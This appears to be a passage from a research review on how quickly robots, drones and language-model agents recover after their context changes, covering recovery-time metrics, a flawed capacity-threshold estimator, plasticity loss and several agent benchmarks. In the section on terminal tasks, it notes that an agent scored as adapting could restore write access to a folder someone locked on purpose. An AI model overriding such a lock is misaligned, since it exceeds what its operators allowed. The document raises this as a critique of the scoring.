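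Some agents never fully recover from a change in context. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds*, Kombo, Haseli and colleagues (2026) had a small drone hover in a 5 m/s wind while it repeatedly updated its model of its own motion. The drone stayed under control, but the wind pushed it out of position and an offset remained despite the updates. Whether this counts as a recovery depends on the tolerance, which the tester should set in advance. The results should also include tests in which the agent did not recover. Averaging recovery time over only the successful tests leaves out the hardest cases, so an agent that fails more often can look faster.

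Total loss matters because adapting can itself add loss. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) simulates a six-legged robot that loses or locks a leg, then tries up to ten gaits with no reset between trials. The paper scores the recovery period and the final gait separately, each from 0 to 1. The adapting robot's final gait scored 0.086 higher than that of a robot that kept its old gait. Its score for the recovery period was only 0.009 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.037, so it may have gained nothing until the search was over. The recovery-period score is the one that matters for a robot that has to leave a dangerous place at once.

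### Timing reward and safety separately

Suppose the braking robot earns reward for speed. After friction suddenly falls, it keeps the same speed for six seconds with too short a gap. Its reward doesn't fall, so its time to 90% is zero. Once its friction estimate has adjusted, a real robot would have to slow down to widen the gap, and its reward would drop just as it was becoming safe. Anyone who watched only the reward would miss the six unsafe seconds and see a problem only when the robot slowed down.

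Looking only at violations is the opposite error. An agent can end its violations by stopping, but it has not adapted if it never starts again. The log should therefore also record each time a shield replaces an action or a fallback takes over. When estimating capacity in the paper on adaptive safety constraints, Tomashevskiy counts a recovery only if the safety layer returned the agent to permitted actions without using the fallback. The paper on adjustment speed does not fully analyze task performance, so it is hard to tell how much useful driving was lost in achieving its lower violation rates.

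### Inference with fixed weights

Recovery time depends most on how the system adapts. An agent can infer the new context from recent history without changing its weights, the numbers in its neural network that are set by training. It can also update the weights during operation. Its developers can collect new data and retrain it, or they can diagnose the problem and write a fix. Many systems can adapt in several of these ways, and a tester can separate their effects by switching off the slower ones. For example, repeating the test with the weights frozen shows how well the agent adapts by inference alone.

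Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for legged robots from 2021, made inference with fixed weights popular in robotics. One network compresses the robot's recent movements into a short list of numbers, which the policy takes as input. Controllers of this generation use the last few hundred milliseconds of movement, which is enough to respond to a heavier load or a softer floor but not to a broken leg.

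Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, extended the history to many seconds. They trained one policy in simulation on a huge variety of randomly generated robots, with a memory that persists from one attempt to the next, even after a fall. They then tested it on real robots it had never encountered, which they also damaged. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward at first but was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off the lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before discovering it could move by swinging its thighs widely. (A caption in the paper gives this time as "tens of seconds".) A two-legged robot with no ankle motors failed on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

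The last result is impressive adaptation, but it is worrying for safety because the policy got the evidence it needed by failing. Each time is also a single figure for one demonstration, with no spread reported, so the times indicate roughly how long adaptation takes but not how reliable it is.

An agent can infer its context quickly even with no earlier observations to draw on. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a drone policy stores what it has inferred about the vehicle in a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step. The researchers accelerated a drone to 4.5 m/s by hand and switched the policy on in mid-air with an empty hidden state. The policy had to infer how the drone responded before losing control of it, and it did so in time.

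This route's weakness is that it depends on what the policy saw in training. Pan and colleagues compared their method with Deep Adaptive Tracking Control, a controller with fixed weights that takes an estimate of the disturbance as an input. Its training covered sideways and vertical accelerations of up to 1 m/s². At 0.5 m/s², it tracked a circle and a figure of eight accurately, but at 2 m/s² it crashed on both. A recovery time measured inside the training range doesn't show what happens outside it, so the test should include some changes beyond that range.

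### Updating the weights during operation

Pan and colleagues' own method updates the policy during flight. It learns the difference between the motion a simple physical model predicts and the drone's real motion, adds this correction to a simulator, and trains the policy there for about 1.5 seconds. The drone receives a new policy every 5 seconds. In simulation and in real wind, it compensated for most of the disturbance after two or three updates, or about 10 to 15 seconds.

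The paper also describes this as adaptation within 5 seconds of training. The three updates do take only 4.5 seconds of computing, but the drone is in the wind for the full 10 to 15 seconds. In another simulation, the disturbance reversed every 15 seconds and the policy adjusted within two updates each time, so it was still adjusting for up to two thirds of the flight. Had the disturbance reversed every 5 seconds, it would probably have changed direction again by the time each new policy was ready.

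Kombo and colleagues update the drone's predictive model instead of its policy. The median update took 6.74 seconds, most of it spent training the new model and the rest checking it before use. The slowest took 8.43 seconds. The controller kept issuing commands 50 times a second during updates. Each update uses data from the last 5 seconds of flight, so a model trained only on the new wind takes almost 12 seconds to be ready after the wind changes, including the time to collect the data and run the update. In a 5 m/s wind, the updates reduced the drone's average error in following a figure of eight from 12.6 to 10.0 cm.

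A third drone experiment gives a similar figure. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the settings of a conventional controller in flight. With a cardboard panel attached as a sail, the drone adapted to changing wind from household fans on a timescale of ten seconds.

Walking robots have taken much longer than drones to adapt. *SLowRL* (2026) reports that a real four-legged robot improved usefully during 60 minutes of training that updated only a small part of its policy, and that the usual practice of updating the whole policy takes hours. During training, a safety filter switched the robot to a conservative recovery policy whenever its state looked dangerous. Drones may adapt faster because a good simple model of their flight is available, while a walking robot has to deal with feet that hit, stick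 and slip.

How fast an agent learns is different from how fast it recovers after its context changes. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a drone raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. The drone was improving on a cautious starting policy, and its context had not changed, so the figure doesn't show how soon it would be safe again after losing part of a propeller.

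### Retraining and fixes by people

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, retrained a two-legged robot for conditions outside its original training. Before retraining, the robot, which weighs about 19 kg, failed every trial with a 15 kg load on its torso and every trial on an oil-covered plastic sheet. For each condition, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data on the real robot, used the data to correct a learned model of its motion, and retrained the policy inside that model. After retraining, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil.

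In simulation, Dai and colleagues also compared retraining with Rapid Motor Adaptation, whose training range they had widened to include both the load and the slippery floor. Rapid Motor Adaptation succeeded in 70% of test segments with the load and 95% on the slippery floor, while retraining succeeded in 97% and 99%. Retraining is slower, though, and a policy tuned to an oily floor may need another half hour of it once the floor is no longer oily.

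More computing power can't eliminate most of that half hour. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained a walking policy from scratch in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, needed less than a minute on four data-centre cards. But training in simulation helps only once the simulator matches the new context, and the data for that come from a robot moving in real time. Dai and colleagues also found that the data have to be varied. When they used data from a single policy, the learned model predicted steady walking for a policy that collapsed at once on the robot. They therefore used 20 different policies to collect data on the real robot, in the conditions where it kept failing. They name safer data collection as future work.

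Searching for a new behaviour takes a similar time. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a search procedure that involves no training got a damaged six-legged robot walking again within an hour. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a trade-off for damaged robots between the speed of adaptation and the size of the change a method can handle. Methods that adjust the policy directly often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the original simulation. Methods that first build a new model of the robot's body can handle much larger changes but need more data.

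There are hardly any measurements of how long fixes written by people take. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, consider a robot that has learned to collect reward by touching objects without lifting them. Someone has to diagnose the problem, change the reward and retrain the robot, which they say "can take days or weeks". They give no data for this, but an organisation can get its own from past incidents by noting when the context changed, when somebody noticed, and when the fix was running on every affected system.

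| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with fixed weights | Four-legged robot with a locked knee (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal) | 2–3 s |
| Inference with fixed weights | The same policy after loss of the lower legs | 7–8 s |
| Weight updates in operation | Drone policy in wind (Pan and colleagues) | about 10–15 s |
| Weight updates in operation | Drone model in wind (Kombo and colleagues) | about 7 s per update |
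| Weight updates in operation | Four-legged robot (*SLowRL*) | 60 min of training |
| Retraining | Two-legged robot on oil or under load (Dai and colleagues) | 30 min of data, plus training |
| Fix by people | Faulty reward (Su and colleagues' estimate) | days or weeks |

The times span more than five orders of magnitude, so a single "adaptation speed" is not very informative for a system that can adapt by several routes. The braking robot can tolerate a lag of only 5 to 10 seconds in steady rain, so it would have to rely on inference.

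### A capacity threshold and its flaw

A safety system needs to condense such results into a figure for how large a change the agent can handle. In the method of the adjustment-speed paper, Tomashevskiy calculates one from a log of training runs:

C = q-quantile of { Aₜ : average violation rate from t to t + H is at most η }

Aₜ is the size of a context shift, in the units of the learned context space. H is the recovery horizon, and η is the highest violation rate that still counts as recovered. C is the q-quantile of the sizes of the logged shifts from which the agent recovered. With q = 0.9, 90% of those shifts are no larger than C.

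Tomashevskiy defends the quantile as a practical rule, correctly noting that anyone with the log can reproduce the result and that a lower q makes the system intervene at smaller forecast shifts. But the rule discards every shift from which the agent did not recover, so C depends heavily on which shifts happened to be in the log.

A constructed log makes this plain. An agent recovers from 99% of small shifts, of size 1, and from 50% of large ones, of size 3. The tester takes the 0.9 quantile:

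| Shifts in the log | Recovered, size 1 | Recovered, size 3 | Position of the 0.9 quantile | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 small, 100 large | 891 | 50 | 847th of 941 | 1 |
| 500 small, 500 large | 495 | 250 | 671st of 745 | 3 |

Both rows describe the same agent. In the second, the method classes large shifts as within the agent's capacity, although the agent recovers from only half of them. C changes from 1 to 3 once large shifts make up more than about 18% of the log. Setting q = 0.5 doesn't prevent this change but raises the threshold to about 66%. If the log contained only large shifts, C would be 3 even for an agent that recovered from one in a hundred.

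The threshold can also rise when the agent gets worse. If the agent's recovery rate for small shifts in the first log dropped from 99% to 40%, it would recover from 360 of the 900 small shifts and 50 of the 100 large ones. The 0.9 quantile is the 369th of these 410, which is a large shift. C would therefore rise from 1 to 3, giving more freedom to an agent that had become much less reliable.

In the paper on adaptive safety constraints, Tomashevskiy instead bases the capacity on the largest recent shift the agent recovered from without the fallback, or uses a cautious default if there was none. Using only recent shifts keeps the figure up to date. But a single lucky recovery can set the maximum, and the agent in the example has a 97% chance of at least one recovery over five large shifts.

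### Estimating the probability of recovery

The remedy is to count the failures as well. For each size of shift, divide the number of recoveries by the number of shifts, and then allow for chance by taking the lower confidence limit of that proportion, a value that the true probability of recovery very likely exceeds. The capacity is the largest size at which this limit, and the limit for every smaller size, meets a target chosen in advance. With a target of 95% and one-sided 95% limits from the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson), the two logs give:

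| Shifts in the log | Lower limit, size 1 | Lower limit, size 3 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 small, 100 large | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 500 small, 500 large | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1 |

The mix of shifts now affects only the precision, and the capacity is 1 in both cases. If the recovery rate for small shifts fell to 40%, size 1 would miss the target too, and the agent would have no proven capacity.

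The lower limit also shows how many tests a safety claim requires. If an agent recovers in all of n tests, the limit is 0.05 to the power 1/n. For five tests that is 0.55, so Dai and colleagues' five successes out of five on the oily floor support a success rate of at least 55%. Their four out of five under the load support at least 34%. Showing a recovery probability of at least 95% takes 59 tests without a failure, and showing at least 99% takes 299. Few laboratories will test a real robot on 299 drops in friction, so much of this evidence will have to come from simulation, with a smaller number of real tests to check that the simulator does not overstate how often the agent recovers.

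These limits hold only if the tests are independent, and a hundred shifts in one long run may not be. They also apply only to the kinds of shift tested and the chosen horizon H. For example, the same agent could have a capacity of 1 for recovery within 5 seconds and 3 for recovery within a minute. When the log comes from ordinary operation, large shifts may be so rare that the limit for them is low for lack of data. The system will then be too cautious about large shifts, which is safer than not being cautious enough.

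### Why capacity has to be measured again

A measurement of an agent's capacity to adapt may be out of date within months. New hardware or a retrained context encoder can change that capacity, but the least obvious cause is loss of plasticity, in which a neural network loses its ability to learn. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier, loss of plasticity can slow new learning while leaving earlier learning intact.

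Loss of plasticity was first reported more than two decades ago, but a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Dohare and colleagues made it widely known. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that standard deep networks lose all plasticity within a few million training steps when the tasks keep changing. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the network's least useful units with new ones.

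That work used fairly small networks, so it did not show whether larger ones would avoid the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models learned eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, measured how quickly its errors fell, and then discarded the copy.

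At first, the larger models got faster at learning Vietnamese, because the other languages helped. Eventually every model got slower. The two smallest did so right after the first cycle, and a model of 83 million parameters after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token turns before the decline was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate to 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and to about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These are long extrapolations, and the changes they measured were small, in the larger models a percent or two. But the decline also appeared in three smaller models that they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so a changing context is not necessary for it.

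Recent work has studied what worsens plasticity loss in reinforcement learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. Noise could speed up the loss in harder tasks but help the network stay plastic in easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training, so even an agent that has trained only briefly can be affected. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of random variation in an agent's own actions also significantly affects plasticity loss.

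How abruptly the context changes may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most experiments in this field switch tasks suddenly, whereas real environments often change gradually. Blending each task into the next considerably reduced the loss of plasticity. An agent that has gone through many sudden switches may therefore have less plasticity left than one that has gone through an equal amount of gradual change.

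Nobody has found a reliable internal warning sign that could replace repeating the tests. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units, and attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) that had become too narrow or too diffuse. None of these followed the decline in learning in every model. In the model with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles after learning began to slow, although growing weights are the expected symptom. In a model with 12 million parameters, learning kept getting worse but the share of nearly inactive units did not rise.

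Their test on a copy is a good template for agents. The tester keeps a few standard changes of context out of the agent's training, because otherwise the agent will get better at the test while it gets worse at everything else. At regular intervals, the tester tries these changes on a copy of the agent, compares the recovery times with earlier ones and discards the copy. In their experiment, this added 5 billion tokens of training to every 40 billion, or an eighth.

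How much of this testing an agent needs depends on how it adapts. Plasticity loss affects agents that update their own weights and agents that developers retrain from existing weights. Retraining from scratch avoids it but takes more training. An agent that adapts only by inference can't lose plasticity while its weights stay fixed, but its capacity to adapt must still be measured again whenever someone changes the weights, the sensors or the machine it controls.

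## How quickly language-model agents adapt

A language-model agent usually adapts by inference, because its weights stay fixed while it works. Whatever it learns about its surroundings enters its context window as text. This limited space holds the task, the agent's earlier actions and their results, and each new result can change the agent's plan. Developers often clear the window between tasks, so many agents also keep records outside it. These may be notes about the environment or a skill library, a collection of reusable procedures such as the clicks that create a new project on a website.

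*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent with two such records. One covers the current situation and starts over each episode. The other covers how the environment responds to actions and carries over between episodes. This second record changes only when new evidence comes in, so it can be out of date after the context changes.

After its context changes, an agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date, gather evidence about what is now true, and change its behaviour. Suppose an agent always saves its results in a certain folder, and that folder has become read-only. It must recognise that the save did not fail because of a typing mistake, find out what is wrong with the folder, and then save elsewhere or change the permissions. Each step can take several exchanges between the model and its environment, so the time it takes to adapt depends on how many exchanges the agent needs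 and how long each one takes.

### Seeing the evidence without using it

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. For tasks that a model had already solved, they identified an assumption behind the solution and broke it without telling the agent. On the easiest of three sets of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 78.6% to 29.4%. Success rates on the three sets fell by an average of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

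These figures don't show how often ordinary software changes make an agent fail, because the researchers kept a change only if it broke the original solution. They also kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, which probably inflates GPT-5.5's results.

When the instructions disclosed the change but not what to do about it, the agents recovered a substantial part of their lost performance, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out what has changed. Yet the agents had often already seen evidence of the change. Weaker agents tended to repeat the failed approach and then stop early, while stronger ones more often used the same kind of evidence to diagnose the problem and make a new plan.

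Success in this test is not always safe behaviour. Singh and colleagues count an agent as having adapted if it restores write access to a read-only folder and finishes the task. If somebody had locked the folder on purpose, restoring access would be a violation.

### A hidden rule that changes without notice

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, followed agents for longer after a change. Their benchmark has 256 evaluation episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. A case consists of eight numbers, and the agent responds with one of four actions, ordered from the weakest intervention to the strongest. Only three of the numbers, called factors, matter. A hidden rule from one of four families combines them:

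- An additive rule takes a weighted sum, so a high value of one factor can make up for a low value of another.
- A conjunctive rule requires every factor to meet its condition, so the weakest one decides.
- A disjunctive rule requires only one factor to meet its condition, so the strongest one decides.
- A lexicographic rule checks the factors in a fixed order and stops at the first decisive one.

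Before each batch, the agent may probe up to 16 cases of its own design and see how well each action would have done. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, and another factor reverses direction, so that high values now call for a weaker intervention instead of a stronger one, or vice versa. The agent can still see its old probes and past scores, but not the batch cases it has already decided.

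Calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for nearly optimal choices and is scaled so that random choices score 0% and perfect choices score 100%. Change recognition measures how fully and correctly the agent identified what changed, based on its descriptions of the rule before and after the change.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Distinct probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
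| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

The two weakest models were close to chance even before the change. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and over the last two batches they were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their own earlier level. The test continues for 40 to 56 decisions after the change, depending on when it comes. On average, none of the six fully recovered in this period, so their recovery times are longer than it by an unknown amount.

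### Which step is slow

To find the causes, Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark, removing one difficulty at a time. When the rule never changed, calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points. When the rule changed but past cases and their results stayed in view, it rose by an average of 9.4 points. Both averages cover six models. With a seventh, Qwen3.5-9B, they are 5.3 and 10.3 points. These runs did not include Gemini-3.8-Flash.

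About half of each episode comes before the change, so 6.2 points is an underestimate of the change's effect. If the whole loss occurs in the second half, the loss in that half is about 12 points.

The larger gain from supplied evidence suggests that gathering useful evidence is the slowest step for many models. They can reason from informative cases but are poor at choosing which cases to probe. Probing more didn't help. When the test required a probe before every batch, GPT-6 Luna's distinct probes rose from 23 to 68, and its accuracy fell by 2.8 points. GPT-6 Sol's rose from 99 to 120, and its accuracy fell by 7.9 points. However, supplied evidence also helps a model learn the original rule, so the gain from it is not a clean measure of adaptation.

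More evidence can slow an agent's adaptation if some of it is old. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.9 points lower when past cases stayed visible. It cut its distinct probes from 42 to 17 and almost stopped repeating earlier ones, even though repeating a probe is the most direct way to find out whether an old result still holds.

The models also often fail to notice that the rule has changed. In 36% of episodes, the model gave identical descriptions of the rule before the change and at the end. The share was 66% for GPT-6 Luna, 22% for GPT-6 Sol and 12% for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

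An agent may not revise its beliefs even after it has noticed the change and gathered the right evidence. Across all models, the agents identified 33.5% of the factors that had left or entered the rule but only 10.8% of the factors whose effect had reversed. In one episode, GPT-6 Sol was scheduling factory production. At first, a rising trend in a production line's output called for weaker intervention, but after the change it called for stronger intervention. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in this trend, and the results showed the new effect. In the next batch, it met a case with a steeply falling trend and chose the strongest action, although the second-weakest was best. At the end of the episode, it still reported that a rising trend called for weaker intervention.

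GPT-6 Sol's accuracy dropped when the rule changed and did not fully recover, although it scored only 0.6 points higher when the rule never changed. It made 99 distinct probes when the rule changed, compared with 57 when it stayed the same, so it may have partly limited its loss of accuracy by exploring more.

### Tools that change

In their field study, Liu and colleagues found that developers had modified or deprecated over half of the tools in the sample. They also tested how agents cope with such changes, using a benchmark of 201 tasks that each require tools from several servers. A language model rewrote the servers' code in five rounds, making one kind of change to a server per round. The changes were meant to keep existing functions working. Another model then scored the agents' work from 1 to 10.

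The three strongest of the 12 models tested began at almost the same level. After five rounds, GPT-5.4 had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen only from 7.15 to 6.77. Some of the weakest models hardly changed because they had little success to begin with.

For the three strongest models, the effect depended on the kind of change:

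| Change to the tools | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Adding a tool | −0.96 |
| Integrating tools | −0.90 |
| Rewriting a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Removing a tool | −0.13 |
| Removing unneeded parameters | +0.08 |
| Replacing a tool | +0.10 |

Removing tools did less damage than adding tools or changing their descriptions, because the removed tools were mostly redundant and the agent had fewer options to consider without them. Additions and new descriptions gave it more to misread. Planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not become much more common. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It succeeded with the original tools, which accepted city names. When a new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked them up, searched for trains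 between only two stations, and missed the other trains.

Because each task starts with an empty history and the current tool descriptions, the agent has no out-of-date notes to correct, so these drops in score do not measure how quickly it relearns. Liu and colleagues also tested 50 older versions of real servers, and scores fell there too, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores fell with both later and earlier versions, probably because the researchers wrote the tasks for the versions in between, and any other version suits those tasks less well.

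On the most heavily changed servers, GPT-5.4 scored 6.24 without extra modules, 6.52 with a planning module, 6.60 with a reflection module (which has the agent review its own work), and 6.71 with a memory module. The memory module thus recovered almost half of the 0.99 points the agent lost when the servers changed. But Liu and colleagues report results for these modules only on the changed servers. If the modules help just as much on the original servers, they improve the agent's general performance rather than its ability to adapt.

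### Skills learned on an older website

A skill library saves time as long as the website stays the same. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested four methods of skill learning on 355 tasks in the web systems GitLab, Magento and WordPress. The agents learned skills on one version of a site and then used them under three kinds of shift. A contextual shift moves the agent to another version or theme of the site, with different menus and page layouts. A perceptual shift changes the page elements that the agent uses to find a button or a field. In an execution shift, pop-up windows block the agent's clicks.

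Across the four methods, the average success rate fell from 46.4% on the original version to 35.5% on the other one. The next table pools both versions:

| Condition | Success rate | Skill calls that failed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added shift | 41.0% | 9.8% | 8.5 |
| Perceptual shift | 35.2% | 16.7% | 9.4 |
| Execution shift | 18.7% | 27.6% | 12.0 |

The method called ASI succeeded in 41.8% of tasks on the new version of the sites and in 15.8% once pop-ups appeared there. The pop-ups must have caused most of this fall by blocking the agent's ordinary clicks. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to skills that are still relevant but no longer work on the current page, yet their data suggest that such skills explain only a small share of them. With pop-ups, ASI made only 0.05 skill calls per task, or one in every 20 tasks, which is too few for failed calls to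 account for a fall of 26 points.

The researchers also tried to adapt the agent without changing its skill library. At each step, their method proposes up to two actions, checks them against the current page, and has the model rank them. With GPT-5 mini, this raised average success from 37.90% to 41.26%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came with pop-ups on the original version of the sites. The method recovered only a small part of the loss, but an agent can apply it on the next click, which makes it much faster than relearning the library.

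### Adapting in context, in weights or both

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that keeps past attempts in its context window with one that updates its weights as it works. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. They presented each environment's tasks one after another and scored the agent on each task before it could learn from it.

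| How the agent adapted | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8% |
| In weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| In context | 49.4% |
| In both | 51.6% |

The in-context figures come from the best of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep. Without weight updates, the other three rules scored between 43.5% and 47.9%. A second way of updating the weights, in which the model learns from its own predictions made with hindsight, scored 27.1%, slightly worse than no adaptation. The agent could learn from 16 parallel attempts at a task at a time, which few deployed agents will be able to do.

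The advantage of context makes sense when there are few tasks, because an agent can use a past attempt in full on the next task, while a weight update changes its behaviour only a little. In the database environment, which had about twice as many tasks as any of the others, reinforcement learning did slightly better than the best in-context rule (33.1% against 32.7%).

Having past attempts in the context window also led the agent to take shortcuts. In the laboratory, it looked around less before acting, which saved time. In the database, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a trial query. On the last task of one run, the unadapted agent ran a query first in all 16 of its attempts, while the in-context agent did so in none of its 16. Adding reinforcement learning restored many of these checks while keeping most of the time savings.

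Since the environments never changed, skipping a check did relatively little harm. If the context had changed, the skipped check might have given the first sign of it. The best-performing rule for keeping attempts could also cause trouble, because it kept successful attempts until the space was full and then admitted no more. In a changing environment, an agent using that rule would keep reading examples from the old context. A rule that dropped the oldest successful attempts scored 47.9%, and it would probably be safer where the context can change.

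### Thinking takes time

The tests described so far pause until the agent acts. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) kept games running while the model worked on its reply. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. It records the age of each action, the time between the observation it was based on and the moment it takes effect. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the agent saw the board, but the reply took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. By the time the snake turned, it had moved one square further, and it hit a fatal obstacle.

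When the games paused for each reply, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of options, in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, Jev was far ahead:

| Model | Seconds per reply | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 | 7.4 |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.5 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.6 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 | 2.4 |
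| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 | 1.5 |

StartLux 27B had the highest score of all 13 models tested, but it was not the fastest in the table. An agent has to choose well and be fast enough for the game. A controller that took 19 seconds per reply would be too slow for the braking robot in steady rain, even if its first reply was correct.

One remedy is to have a slower model do the thinking in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2. The method needs an environment that can be paused and reset, and traffic on a real road can't be. If the rules of the games changed, the instructions would be out of date until the slower model revised them.

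Another remedy is to think and act at the same time. Wen and colleagues built an agent in which one process reasons at length while another uses the unfinished reasoning to act quickly. When the games were hard and time was short, it beat agents that only planned or only reacted. But Schneider and colleagues found that this design did poorly with a model trained only on games that paused. On tasks outside its training, it earned 18% of the reward on average, against 83% for a model they trained under a running clock.

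Their training had three parts, and tests on Snake show what each contributed. The time limit is the number of tokens the model can generate before the game moves on:

| Training | Reward, limit of 200 tokens | Reward, limit of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Paused games only | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Running games | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Running games, with new observations added during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 |
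| The same, with the time limit tightened gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Without new observations, a model that is still reasoning keeps using the board as it was when the reasoning began. Receiving them lets the model correct itself partway through. They helped much less under the tighter time limit, presumably because the model had so little time to use them.

### Recovery time and harm along the way

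Most of these tests compare success with and without a change, but few record how long the agent takes to recover or what harm it does in the meantime. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. In its grid game, the agent collects keys and leaves through a door, and it loses points when it runs into hazards. Conditions such as the reliability of its moves can change every 25 steps.

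On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 38% of games and GPT-5 mini in 30%. In the games each won, Gemini 3 Pro averaged −22.3 points and GPT-5 mini −2.2. Gemini 3 Pro is the better agent if judged by success alone, but it incurred far larger penalties. The averages exclude lost games, where penalties may have been even larger.

The tests also differ in how recent their models are:

| Test | Among the strongest models tested | Main measures |
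|---|---|---|
| AdaExploreBench | Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-6 Sol | Accuracy in each batch, before and after the change |
| Changed terminal tasks (Singh and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 | Success with and without the change |
| Changed tools (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Quality of work at three stages of change |
| SkillShift-Bench | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Success, steps and failed skill calls |
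| Grid game (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | Success, steps and penalties |
| RealtimeBench | GPT-6.1-sol, Jev | Progress in the game and reply time |

None of these tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026, which may well adapt faster. Better reasoning would help with choosing evidence and with revision, but it would add to the lag if it also made each reply longer.

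Only AdaExploreBench tracks performance closely enough after a change to give any indication of recovery time, and it counts in batches instead of seconds. A rough conversion to seconds assumes that an agent needs two replies per batch, one to probe and one to decide, and that each reply takes 19 seconds, as GPT-6.1-sol's did in RealtimeBench. Five batches would then take just over three minutes, and the models in AdaExploreBench had not fully recovered after five batches. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that schedules a factory's production for the next day, but an agent that approves card payments could make thousands of decisions under the old rule in that time.

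## The shortest delay any agent can achieve

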